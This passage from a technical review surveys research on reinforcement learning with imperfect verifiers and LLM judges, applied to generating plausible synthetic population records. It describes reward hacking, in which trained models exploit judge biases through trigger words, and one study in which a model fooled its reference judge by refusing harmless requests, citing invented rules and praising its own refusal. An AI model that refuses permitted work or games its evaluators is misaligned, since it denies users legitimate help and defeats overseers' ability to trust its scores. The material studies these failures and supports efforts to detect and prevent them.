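GRPO does divide by the standard deviation. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that random errors then multiply the signal by

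J × √( g(1 − g) ) / √( q(1 − q) )

For the example judge, this factor is 0.69 when 60% of the records are plausible, 0.51 at 95% and 0.28 at 99%. The signal weakens as the sampler improves because false rejections start to outnumber correct ones. If 99% of 1,000 records are plausible, the judge rejects about 50 plausible records and 7 implausible ones.

Rad and colleagues use J to predict the whole course of training. In their simplest model, the generator makes one kind of good output and one kind of bad. If b is the share of bad output, η the learning rate and s the standard deviation of the rewards, then

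rate of change of b = −η × (J / s) × b²(1 − b)²

If J is positive, training eliminates the bad output. If J is zero, the share of bad output stays the same on average, and if J is negative, it grows until bad output dominates. Training with a J of 0.5 is estimated to need roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect checker, but to reach the same final result.

Their model also implies that when there are several kinds of good output, GRPO without a KL penalty ends up producing only the kind that was most common at the start. This happens even with a perfect judge, because training strengthens each kind in proportion to how often the generator already produces it. This is a problem for anyone generating a population, since in theory the planner's city would eventually contain only one type of resident.

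A KL penalty counteracts this, but it also lets random errors affect the final result. These errors reduce the factor by which training multiplies the odds of a plausible record from e^(1/β) to e^(J/β). In the earlier example, where 80% of the old records were plausible and β was 0.5, a J of 0.65 lowers the final plausible share from 97% to 94%. The planner could recover the 97% by multiplying β by J, which gives a β of 0.325. El Mansouri and colleagues prove a similar result for GRPO, which settles at a lower accuracy when the rewards contain random errors and the penalty stays the same.

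### Experiments with random errors

Rad and colleagues tested their prediction by training a language model with three billion parameters on 10,239 Python programming problems. They ran each program against a set of tests, then changed some of the results at random before rewarding the model. They did five runs of 1,410 training steps for each setting. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

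| J | Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The results fit the prediction about the sign of J. The runs were too short to show whether training with a lower J eventually catches up.

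In the two settings with a J of 0.3, false acceptances did more damage than false rejections. The formula for GRPO may explain why. When only 13% of programs are correct, a checker that makes only false acceptances preserves 23% of the signal, while one that makes only false rejections preserves 52%. The order reverses once more than half of the programs are correct. At 95%, the checker with only false acceptances would preserve 54% of the signal, and the one with only false rejections 14%. If the sampler is already fairly good, random false acceptances are therefore not necessarily the more harmful error in reward training, although they are in filtering.

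Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, looked at which errors occur together. They trained two language models on 374 short Python exercises, with three tests per exercise and 16 attempts at a time. The reward was the share of tests that a program passed. They reversed 10% of the results in four patterns and then scored the trained models on 90 other exercises with the true tests:

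| Results reversed together | Qwen3 8B, best score | GLM4 9B, best score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| One test of one program | 0.854 | 0.875 |
| All tests of one program | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| One test of all 16 programs | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All tests of all 16 programs | 0.891 | 0.900 |

Errors on single programs lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.6 points, while errors shared by the whole group lowered them by at most 1.4. Several of these scores come from only one or two runs, but the pattern is the same for both models.

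Reversing every result in a group changes the sign of every advantage. If this happens in 10% of groups, the average advantage is still 0.8 times the true one (0.9 − 0.1), and the comparisons within any one group are either all right or all backwards. Errors on single programs at the same rate give the same average reward, but they can make only some of the comparisons within a group wrong. Suppose all 16 programs in a group are correct. The model learns nothing if the checker makes no errors or reverses every result. But if the checker rejects one program, that program gets an advantage of −3.9, and the model learns to avoid a correct solution.

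Plesner and colleagues varied the error rate only for the mildest pattern, in which all tests of all 16 programs are reversed together. These are the best scores for Qwen3 8B, from three to six runs per rate. The scores at 10% differ slightly from those in the previous table because some of these runs were longer.

| Share of groups reversed | J | Best score | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.900 | |
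| 5% | 0.9 | 0.888 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.894 | 0.6 |
| 15% | 0.7 | 0.892 | 0.8 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.896 | 0.4 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 0.884 | 1.7 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.880 | 2.1 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.817 | 8.3 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.599 | 30.1 |

Chance could account for the losses at reversal rates up to 20%, though the true losses could also be larger. At a 50% reversal rate, J is zero, but the model improved on its untrained score of 0.487. A separate penalty for answers without a code block, which the reversals did not affect, probably helped.

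A plausibility judge labels one record at a time, so its random errors resemble those on single programs. The loss of nearly four points at a 10% error rate is therefore a better guide for planning than the flat first half of this table. The comparison is still loose, because these are code tasks and every error was independent of the program's content.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with a language model that read the code and predicted whether each test would pass. The trained model's best score was 0.900 with the true tests, 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. Both judges recognised more than 90% of the passes, but the smaller one was wrong more often when it predicted a pass. With the smaller judge, the trained model's score peaked early and fell to 0.652 while the judge's rewards kept rising, possibly because the model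 was learning to exploit the judge's mistakes. They did only one run with each judge.

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reversed 40% of the rewards in mathematics training and still raised a model's accuracy from 5% to 72%, compared with 75% without errors. Tolerance for errors varies between models. Gupta and Joshi note that Llama 3.1 8B collapsed in the same study when 30% of the rewards were wrong, although J was still 0.4. In tests by El Mansouri and colleagues, random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model and the error rates.

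More computing power may not make up for random errors either. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* describes training two small models on school mathematics with random errors in the rewards. Giving the models many more attempts per problem did not close the accuracy gap the errors caused. "Rate, not fate" is therefore a result about an idealised model, and anyone training on a fixed budget should expect random errors to lower final quality as well as slow training.

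### Wrong labels that repeat the model's own mistakes

Errors that recur can do harm even when they are uncommon. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a mathematics model against an answer key that contained wrong answers taken from the model's own failed attempts. An earlier study had found that models could learn surprisingly well from the same kind of data, but Zhu and Kang discovered that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were right. They removed these and kept 12,769 problems.

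Training on an answer key with 10% of its answers wrong lowered accuracy by 1.5 points compared with training on correct answers, averaged over five benchmarks. When every answer was wrong, accuracy fell by 9.8 points. The model's average reward was 149% higher with the wrong key than with the correct one, because the model already tended to give those wrong answers. Its attempts also became less varied, which left it fewer chances to find the right answers.

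These results differ from those of Plesner and colleagues partly because the wrong answer key stayed the same throughout training. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors every time an exercise came up, so a solution that the checker wrongly rejected once would usually earn its reward the next time. The same difference separates the judge that makes new errors in each round of filtering from the one that repeats its verdicts.

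The errors also rewarded something the model already tended to do. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* explains that a label influences this kind of training only if the model can produce an output that matches it. Training therefore can't reinforce a wrong answer that the model never gives, but it strengthens one that the model often gives. When the label is a common wrong answer, the checker accepts that answer and rejects the right one, so J is negative for that problem even if its average across problems is well above zero.

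The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. With half of the answer key wrong, five improved versions of the training method scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary training on correct answers. Plesner and colleagues' model dropped 30 points when they reversed half of its groups. A half-wrong key still gives correct rewards on half of the problems, whereas reversing half of the groups at random removes the useful average signal from every problem. The studies also used different tasks and models, so the sizes of the drops are not directly comparable.

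Errors made by people can be as damaging as errors made by models. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from a dataset for training models to turn questions into database queries and found errors in 62% of them. Correcting those errors raised the accuracy of five models by 5.7 to 12.1 points.

Recurring errors also explain a result from training with real software tests, which often miss the same bugs every time. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports reward training with such tests in three families of language model. J was positive, so the theory of Rad and colleagues predicts that wrong programs should gradually disappear. But the share of wrong programs that passed fell in only one family. It stayed flat in the other two, even when training ran for twice as long. A buggy program that always passes receives the same reward as a correct one, so training does not favor the correct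 one. The theory misses this because it assumes that every wrong program has the same chance of passing.

Both kinds of error probably occur in plausibility judging. A prompted judge may give inconsistent verdicts on an 81-year-old lawyer but reject every young widow. If the generator is a language model, a judge from the same family could make the same mistakes about the world, and its wrong verdicts would then resemble the answer key made from the model's own failures.

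### Correcting for known error rates

If the TPR and FPR are known, the planner can change the rewards to cancel the average effect of random errors:

corrected reward = (verdict − FPR) / J

For the example judge, a yes becomes 1.08 and a no becomes −0.46. Plausible records then average 1 (0.95 × 1.08 − 0.05 × 0.46) and implausible ones average 0, as they would with a perfect judge.

El Mansouri and colleagues tried this with existing reward models, which are networks trained to score answers. They estimated the error rates on a fifth of the problems and trained on the rest. In the best case, a small Llama model's accuracy on school mathematics rose from 52.5% to 59.2%. Most other gains in mathematics were two to five points. On programming problems, where the reward model accepted 53% of the wrong programs, the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 points.

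When the planner uses one TPR and one FPR for all records, the correction divides every advantage by the same number. This strengthens the reward relative to the KL penalty but leaves comparisons between records unchanged, so the planner could get the same effect by lowering β. Under GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation cancels even that effect, so El Mansouri and colleagues also have to adjust the divisor.

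One comparison in the results happens to show how much accuracy varies from run to run. Correcting the reward but keeping GRPO's usual divisor should make no difference, yet with one reward model accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.8%. If chance can change accuracy by almost four points, it could also explain many of the gains.

Estimating the rates also takes a fair number of labels. Under a cautious bound derived by El Mansouri and colleagues, the planner would need about 520 plausible and 520 implausible records to estimate a J of 0.65 to within 20% of its value with 95% confidence. The researchers created their wrong answers by changing numbers or adding bugs, so their FPR estimates may not apply to mistakes a model makes naturally.

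*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) derives the same correction and a second, "forward" correction that needs only the rate of false rejections. This rate is easier to track during training because only the rejected items need checking. According to Gupta and Joshi, the paper's system sends about 10% of the rejections to a small second model. When the checker wrongly rejected answers because of their format, the correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real checkers, the gains were 1.2 to 2.8 points.

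Neither correction identifies which verdicts are wrong. If the judge rejects every widow under 25 and almost nobody else, raising the reward for all accepted records won't correct the bias against young widows. Zhu and Kang found that the forward correction did no better than ordinary GRPO, even when given the true error rates for their wrong answer key. On the database queries, models trained with it scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower than those trained on corrected examples. To fix recurring errors, the planner has to find and correct the wrong labels or change the prompt that produces them.

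### The pattern across studies

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the type of error matters more than how often it occurs. Random errors mostly slow learning, but they also lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed or there is a KL penalty. Errors tied to particular inputs, such as a wrong answer key, reduce accuracy gradually or do limited harm. False acceptances that the model can learn to trigger are the most dangerous, because they can stop progress or cause a collapse even if they are rare at the start.

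Accuracy still matters within each type. In one cited study, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made the model worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. These thresholds are unlikely to apply to plausibility, where a judge's accuracy depends heavily on the share of plausible records.

The evidence also comes from a narrow set of models. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from Alibaba's Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical. One Qwen model gained 29.1 points on a mathematics benchmark after training on correct rewards, but it also gained 21.4 points after training on random rewards, which have a J of zero and should produce no gain. Researchers still disagree about why random rewards helped. The model may have seen the benchmark's problems before, since most of the gain disappeared on a newer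 test.

The formula for the accepted set applies to any sampler because it only counts records. The figures for reward training come from language models solving problems with one right answer, so they are much less certain for a small program that generates residents.

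## When the generator learns to trigger the judge's mistakes

Exploitable errors can spread because reward training strengthens whatever the judge accepts.

### How a mistake spreads

The judge that accepts any occupation a parent shares will accept a child lawyer whose mother is a lawyer. Once the sampler happens to produce such a record, the reward makes similar records more likely. The next batch has more of them, along with a child surgeon whose father is a surgeon, and these receive rewards too. An *exploit* is an implausible record that benefits from an exploitable error.

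In this made-up run, the judge makes no other mistakes:

| Stage | Plausible | Exploits | Other implausible records | Judge accepts | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 1% | 39% | 61% | 2.5% |
| Middle | 75% | 10% | 15% | 85% | 40% |
| End | 55% | 43% | 2% | 98% | 96% |

At first the sampler improves, because it produces fewer of the records that the judge correctly rejects. Later, few of those remain, and records that exploit the judge's mistakes start to replace plausible ones. The acceptance rate rises throughout, so a planner who watched only that number would think the sampler kept improving.

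Plausible records and exploits earn the same reward, so it isn't obvious why one should replace the other. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive the condition for a checker that accepts every correct item. If q is the share of exploits among accepted records, q grows when

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q × ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

Here s_G, s_H and s_N are the average changes to the generator's settings that would make plausible records, exploits and rejected records more likely. The second term is never negative, and it grows with q because exploits influence training more when they are common. The first term is positive if changes that favour plausible records over rejected ones also favour exploits over plausible ones.

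For a sampler that stores a separate score for each of the three kinds of record, the first term is −1 and the second is 2q. Exploits then spread only if they already make up more than half of the accepted records. But most samplers use the same settings for different kinds of record. One that learns to match people's occupations to their parents' may do so for children as well as adults, though the match is plausible only for adults. Exploits can then spread from a much smaller share. In a simulation by Moya and colleagues, correctness rose throughout when exploits began as 10% of accepted items, rose and then fell when they began as 30%, and fell from the start when they began as 50%.

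### Filtering and reward training

One round of filtering can't do this much damage, because it multiplies the share of any type of record by at most 1 divided by the acceptance rate, provided the sampler reproduces the accepted set faithfully. If the judge accepts 61% of records, those that exploit its mistakes can grow from 1% of the output to at most about 1.6%.

If the judge accepts exploits more reliably than plausible records, exploits can gradually replace those records over many rounds, as in the earlier example where the plausible share peaked in the fourth round. A sampler that generalises can also learn the pattern behind a few accepted exploits and produce new ones.

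Selecting records by score is riskier than using a yes-or-no filter. Suppose one record in a thousand is an exploit that outscores everything else. If the planner keeps the best of every 4 records, 0.4% of the kept records are exploits. That share rises to 10% if it keeps the best of every 100, and to 63% if it keeps the best of every 1,000. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, warns that larger pools can make the problem worse. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that a generator retrained repeatedly on its own highest-scoring output converges on the region with the highest scores. If that region contains exploits, the generator ends up producing them.

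Reward training speeds this up because it uses more records and each update builds on the last. In the earlier comparison, refitting used 20,000 records and reward training used 512,000. A type of exploit that makes up one record in 10,000 would appear about twice during refitting and about 51 times during reward training, even if training never made it more common.

Reward training does not do more harm for the same amount of change, though. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) compared it with best-of-n selection, using a separate reference model in place of people. For best-of-n, the reference score followed the curve

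R = d × (α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original generator, and α and β are constants that depend on the models. The score peaks at d = α/2β and then falls. At a given KL divergence, reward training had both improved and overshot less than best-of-n had. Its danger is that it can keep going. A KL penalty did not measurably improve the reference score that the generator reached at a given divergence.

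### Delay, plateau or collapse

Egashira and colleagues tested which mistakes a generator exploits and how much harm follows. They trained language models to add and subtract decimals, a task with exact answers, so they could count every wrong verdict from the checker. Each model trained for 500 steps, at 256 answers per step, with a checker that made one kind of mistake. The table gives accuracy on 500 new questions.

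| Checker's mistake | Qwen3 1.7B | OLMo3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that contain a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
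| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors and systematic false rejections mostly slowed learning, and the model still ended up near the accuracy it reached with a perfect checker. However, OLMo didn't fully catch up when the checker rejected half of its right answers. With the formatting mistake, the models stopped using the mark. When the checker rejected every right answer in English, Qwen switched to Chinese and was only delayed. These changes of format don't matter much in arithmetic, but a sampler that learns to avoid young widows in the same way no longer covers the whole population.

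Accepting near misses caused a plateau. By about step 50, the checker accepted almost every answer, so the model had little left to learn from. Opening answers with "Certainly" had a similar effect. The models that did this then mostly got the arithmetic right, but they had no reason to improve further.

The "python" mistake caused a *collapse*. The models wrote what looked like code, which they couldn't run, and then gave an arbitrary number as its output. Training rewarded this until it replaced the arithmetic.

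To find out why the two words differed, Egashira and colleagues measured each trigger's *conditional advantage*:

C(t) = average of A*(y) over the answers y that contain trigger t

A*(y) is the advantage that answer y would receive from a perfect checker. A positive C(t) means that answers with the trigger tend to be better than average. They then trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a checker that accepted any answer containing a particular three-word phrase. Four of the phrases show the pattern:

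| Phrase | Share of answers at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

A phrase that accompanies good answers spreads with them, even if it is fairly rare at first, and leads to a plateau. A common phrase that accompanies bad answers leads to a collapse, as in the "reason step by" run, where the model repeated its instructions instead of answering. A rarer phrase that accompanies bad answers tends to disappear, because the correct answers that also earn rewards seldom contain it.

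The mistake also has to be easy to trigger reliably. Models struggled to exploit a checker that accepted any answer within a narrow range of lengths, and most of those runs ended in delay. When the "python" mistake occurred only half the time, the models did not exploit it and lost very little.

The initial false positive rate predicted the outcome poorly. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer began with fewer false acceptances than one that accepted them on both sides, yet it did more harm, especially to OLMo. The broad pattern held across three training algorithms and in a model with 32 billion parameters, but all of these results come from deliberately simple mistakes on one arithmetic task.

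If the pattern carries over to plausibility, the planner should check what else is true of the records that contain a trigger. Most records of people who share a parent's occupation describe plausible adults, so a judge that favours shared occupations would probably cause a plateau. A judge that accepts any record of a child with a job described in detail could cause a collapse if such records are common at the start.

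### How long a mistake can stay hidden

A language-model judge usually has several biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a generator is exploiting. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore added known biases to a judge one at a time. Depending on the bias, the judge gave a bonus for certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise or a particular layout. For each bias, they trained a four-billion-parameter model on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions.

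The model exploited six of the eight combinations, starting between step 68 and step 478. It generally found a bias sooner if the favoured feature already tended to appear in good answers, which fits the result on conditional advantage. In five of the six runs, the feature's frequency then rose by at least 40% within 100 steps. On health questions, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without an added bias, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bias.

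A trial run of 100 steps would have missed four of the six exploits. The model never exploited two of the biases, which favoured features that were rare in their tasks. Longer training might have exposed these biases too.

### When the reference judge is fooled too

Checking the output with a stronger judge that plays no part in training can fail as a safeguard, as Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) show in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, which scored chat answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores, then trained three chat models on rewards from the smaller judges for up to 1,200 steps.

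Some of the small judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. Most of those that reasoned were trained on the reference judge's written reasoning as well as its scores. Agreement below is measured with Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement.

| Judge used for training | Agreement with reference judge | Chat models' final scores from reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
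| 14B, no reasoning, with written criteria for each request | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, not taught the reference judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, taught the reference judge's reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, taught the reference judge's reasoning | 89.3 | High |

Agreement before training did not predict the result. With judges that didn't reason, most chat models eventually earned the top score from the training judge while their scores from the reference judge rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented it.

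The high scores in the last two rows turned out to be false. Liu and colleagues inspected 100 outputs from a Llama model trained with the 4B reasoning judge, and all of them used the same strategy. The model refused a harmless request, such as one for an essay about good habits, cited an invented rule against it, and added a note saying that the refusal was correct. The researchers rewrote the reference judge's prompt to target this strategy, but the judge still gave high scores.

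On a public test with a different judge, GPT-4.1, the same model's creative writing was preferred to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which placed the model above Gemini 2.5. Both judges came from OpenAI, so the experiment doesn't show whether a judge from another developer would make the same mistakes.

The small judges probably learned the reference judge's mistakes along with its reasoning. Chat models trained with a reasoning judge that had not been trained on this reasoning fooled only that judge. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

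People can also write text to fool a judge, but here a fairly small model learned to do it through ordinary reward training. The planner should expect more of this behaviour in generated conversations and free-text descriptions than in records with a fixed list of fields, which leave the sampler no room to add arguments for its own output.

### Wrong verdicts and badly written criteria

A generator can also earn high scores for poor output when the judge applies its criteria correctly but the criteria leave something out. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this problem separately from the judge's mistakes. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions, using a judge that checked each answer against a list of criteria. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 served as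 the reference.

The measure of wrong verdicts was the share of newly satisfied criteria that all three panel members rejected. A criterion was newly satisfied if the training judge marked it as satisfied but had not done so at the previous check, 25 steps earlier. With a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, the share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend.

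The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes, but both judges made the same kinds in similar proportions. In 36% of cases, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. In 35%, it gave credit for something the answer implied but never stated, and in 29% it accepted a related point in place of the required one. The first kind matters for the question "Could all the details be true of one person?", since a judge could check two details and overlook the third.

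To measure problems with the criteria, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from before and after training with the stronger judge. In medicine, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the criteria, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged overall quality. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the weight in the criteria rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. Mahmoud and colleagues consider this imbalance a likely but unproven cause. The reference panel was also made up of models, so it may share some of the judges' mistakes.

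A planner can separate the two problems by asking people whether each accepted record meets the written criteria and whether it is plausible. If a record doesn't meet the criteria, the judge made a mistake, and a better judge may help. If it meets the criteria but is implausible, the planner needs to rewrite the prompt. For example, a prompt that asked only about age and occupation would let the sampler fill its households with impossible relationships, no matter how accurate the judge was.

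### Signs of exploitation

Detecting whether the generator is exploiting the judge's mistakes requires information from outside the training log. Moya and colleagues prove that this log of records, verdicts and updates would look the same whether the accepted records were right or wrong. The most direct sign of exploitation is a growing gap between the share of new records that the judge accepts and the share that people accept.

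Checking with a stronger judge costs less than checking with people, but it is less reliable. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes running such a check every 20 training steps, with a stronger judge from a different model family. The check measures the share of criteria that the training judge marks as met and the stronger judge rejects. Given the result of Liu and colleagues, agreement between two judges is not enough to rule out exploitation.

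Repeated phrases are another sign that a generator is exploiting the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that rewrote prompts to improve a judge's scores. It learned to open every explanation with the same passage, full of terms the judge rewarded. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports models that settled on high-scoring templates regardless of the input. In one test that rewarded only the format of answers about charts, the reward rose 4.7-fold while accuracy rose 1.1-fold. The survey by Gupta and Joshi includes a study in which 94% of a model's outputs became the same short phrase.

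For records with fixed fields, the planner can count combinations instead of phrases. One round of exact filtering with a 61% acceptance rate can multiply any record type's share by at most 1.64 (1/0.61). If the share of working children with a parent in the same job rises tenfold, the sampler has learned something beyond filtering, and people should read those records.

Exploitation usually reduces variety, but this is a weaker sign because GRPO without a KL penalty can do the same even with a perfect judge. A sudden jump in scores is also worth investigating. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the reference judge's scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps, then climbed quickly once the chat models had learned the exploit.

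A language model can help look for these signs. Wang and colleagues built an agent that compared early and late outputs in the training log without being told which bias the researchers had added. It detected all six cases of exploitation and dated the start of each to within 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that looked at one step at a time missed three of the six. These results don't contradict the proof by Moya and colleagues, because the agent uses its own knowledge of what a good answer looks like. It could miss an exploit that looks normal.

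### Remedies

Egashira and colleagues alternated the faulty checker with a perfect one. Using the perfect checker at one step in ten turned most plateaus into delays, but the "python" collapse required it at every second step. The models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. If people supplied the perfect checker's labels at half a minute each, labeling one step in ten would take about 107 hours, and labeling every second step would take about 533 hours.

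Moya and colleagues use trusted labels more directly, by auditing some of the accepted items and making the exploits they find less probable. They first remove any part of this adjustment that would slow the rise in acceptance. They tested the method on a small language model that had to replace digits according to rules, with a checker that looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and a right ending. With ordinary GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing every accepted answer raised correctness to 97.2%, and auditing a quarter of them raised it to 95.2%. The audits were always right and the exploit was simple, so the benefit is likely to be smaller when fallible people do the auditing and the exploits are varied.

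The labeled records should come from both the original sampler and the trained one. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) explains that the original sampler seldom produces rare records that the judge overrates, but the trained one often does. If the judge underrates typical records, the trained sampler has moved away from them, so only samples from the original reveal the mistake. The paper's method, envelope sampling, draws from a distribution that covers both kinds of record.

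*RLAC* (2025) trains a critic alongside the generator. Unlike the plausibility classifier described earlier, this critic is a language model that points to the detail most likely to be wrong. An external validator then checks that detail. The critic earns a reward if the detail is wrong, and the generator earns one if it is right. The critic therefore keeps looking for new mistakes as the generator changes.

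On eight-sentence biographies, with Wikipedia as the validator's source, this method raised an eight-billion-parameter model's factual precision from 0.653 to 0.889. Checking every fact gave 0.867 and took almost six times as many checks. Training against a fixed reward model gave 0.723.

In tests on a smaller model, precision was slightly higher with a critic that did not learn than with the full method (0.825 against 0.817), but this was because the generator stated fewer facts. It gave 17.8 correct facts per biography instead of 21.6. When the validator gave random answers, precision fell just below its level before training.

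On programming problems, a fixed critic's success rate at finding real bugs fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the learning critic's stayed above 39%. Final accuracy differed only slightly, at 93.3% against 92.1%.

The validator is the hard part for the planner, because no encyclopedia lists every plausible resident. The biography experiments used between 38,400 and 76,800 checks. At half a minute each, even the smaller number would take one person 320 hours. Code could check clear rules, such as minimum ages, and people could check a sample of the rest.

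In the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, a stronger judge gave fewer wrong verdicts but could not fix the criteria. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes fixing them before training begins. *Rubric Dropout* instead leaves out a random selection of criteria at each step, so the generator's training target keeps changing. For plausibility, the planner would have to make sure that an impossible record can't pass because the criterion that would have caught it was missing.

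Training the judge on known exploits also helps. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, it cut the average number of false acceptances per training run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses. A new search still found inputs that the improved judges wrongly accepted 9% to 31% of the time. That error rate may be tolerable in some cases, since models did not exploit the "python" mistake when it worked only half the time.

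Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that when several judges share a doubt, combining them into a jury doesn't remove it, and the trained model learns to refuse to answer.

**Early stopping.** The planner can save the sampler at regular intervals and keep the version that people rate highest. This helps when quality rises and then falls, but it can't improve quality that has levelled off. In the medical experiment with the weak judge, the model's score on a separate health test peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

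Mahmoud and colleagues found a way to choose the stopping point without a reference judge. They had the model write answers with the criteria in the prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers became when they removed the criteria. In all four main runs, this drop in probability was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, whereas the training judge's score kept rising almost to the end. The method needs a language model that can read the criteria, so it won't work for a small statistical sampler.

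## Plausible cases the judge rejects and population errors it cannot see

Plausible records that the judge wrongly rejects are missing from the finished data, so nobody reading it will notice them. If the judge rejects some groups more often than others, the mix of people changes even when every remaining record is plausible. The generator can also get the mix wrong by itself, and a judge that evaluates one record at a time can't detect that.

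### How unequal rejection changes the data

Suppose 10% of the sampler's plausible records describe people in three-generation households. The judge accepts 70% of these and 95% of the other plausible records. Out of 1,000 plausible records, it keeps 70 of the 100 from three-generation households and 855 of the other 900, so the group's share falls from 10% to 7.6% (70 of 925). In odds,

new odds = old odds × (group's acceptance rate / everyone else's acceptance rate)

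The ratio here is 0.74. If the planner retrains the sampler on the accepted records and the judge makes a new decision each time, the group's odds are multiplied by 0.74 in every round, so its share falls to 5.7% after two rounds and 4.3% after three. If the judge always repeats its verdicts, the share stays at 7.6%, but the kinds of household it rejects are permanently lost.

The judge's overall TPR still looks good at 92.5%. In a test with 400 plausible records, about 40 would come from the group. If the judge accepts 28 of them, the 95% interval for the group's TPR is 55% to 82%, compared with 92% to 97% for everyone else. The gap is clear only if the planner calculates the two rates separately. A group that makes up 1% of the records would have about four in the test, too few for a useful estimate of its TPR.

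### Who gets rejected

*Data Caricatures* (2025) tested 16 automated filters, including some language-model judges, that developers use to choose web text for training language models. Thirteen were more likely to remove text in African American Language than text in White Mainstream English. An older filter, a list of banned words, also changed how common some features of the dialect were. Leaving out "is" or "are", as in "he running", was the most common feature before filtering but far less common afterwards.

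These filters assess language, toxicity or quality, not plausibility, and a classifier identified the dialects, so the result is only a reason to suspect that plausibility judges have a similar problem. This matters most for generated conversations, where a judge might reject dialect as unnatural.

Asking the judge to take a particular group's point of view may make its errors worse. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared the labels of 23 open models with those of human annotators on three subjective tasks. When the prompt didn't describe the annotator, the models' labels were closest to those of White, college-educated people. Adding demographic profiles moved the labels further from those of minority groups, especially on offensiveness. Whether a person could exist is less subjective than whether a remark is offensive, but people still disagree about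 what a normal household is.

### The minimal-pair study

The most detailed evidence on what language models wrongly reject comes from grammar tests. A *minimal pair* is two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, with only one meant to be acceptable. A language model passes if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. Test developers normally ask people to check the pairs, because native speakers sometimes disagree with the intended answer.

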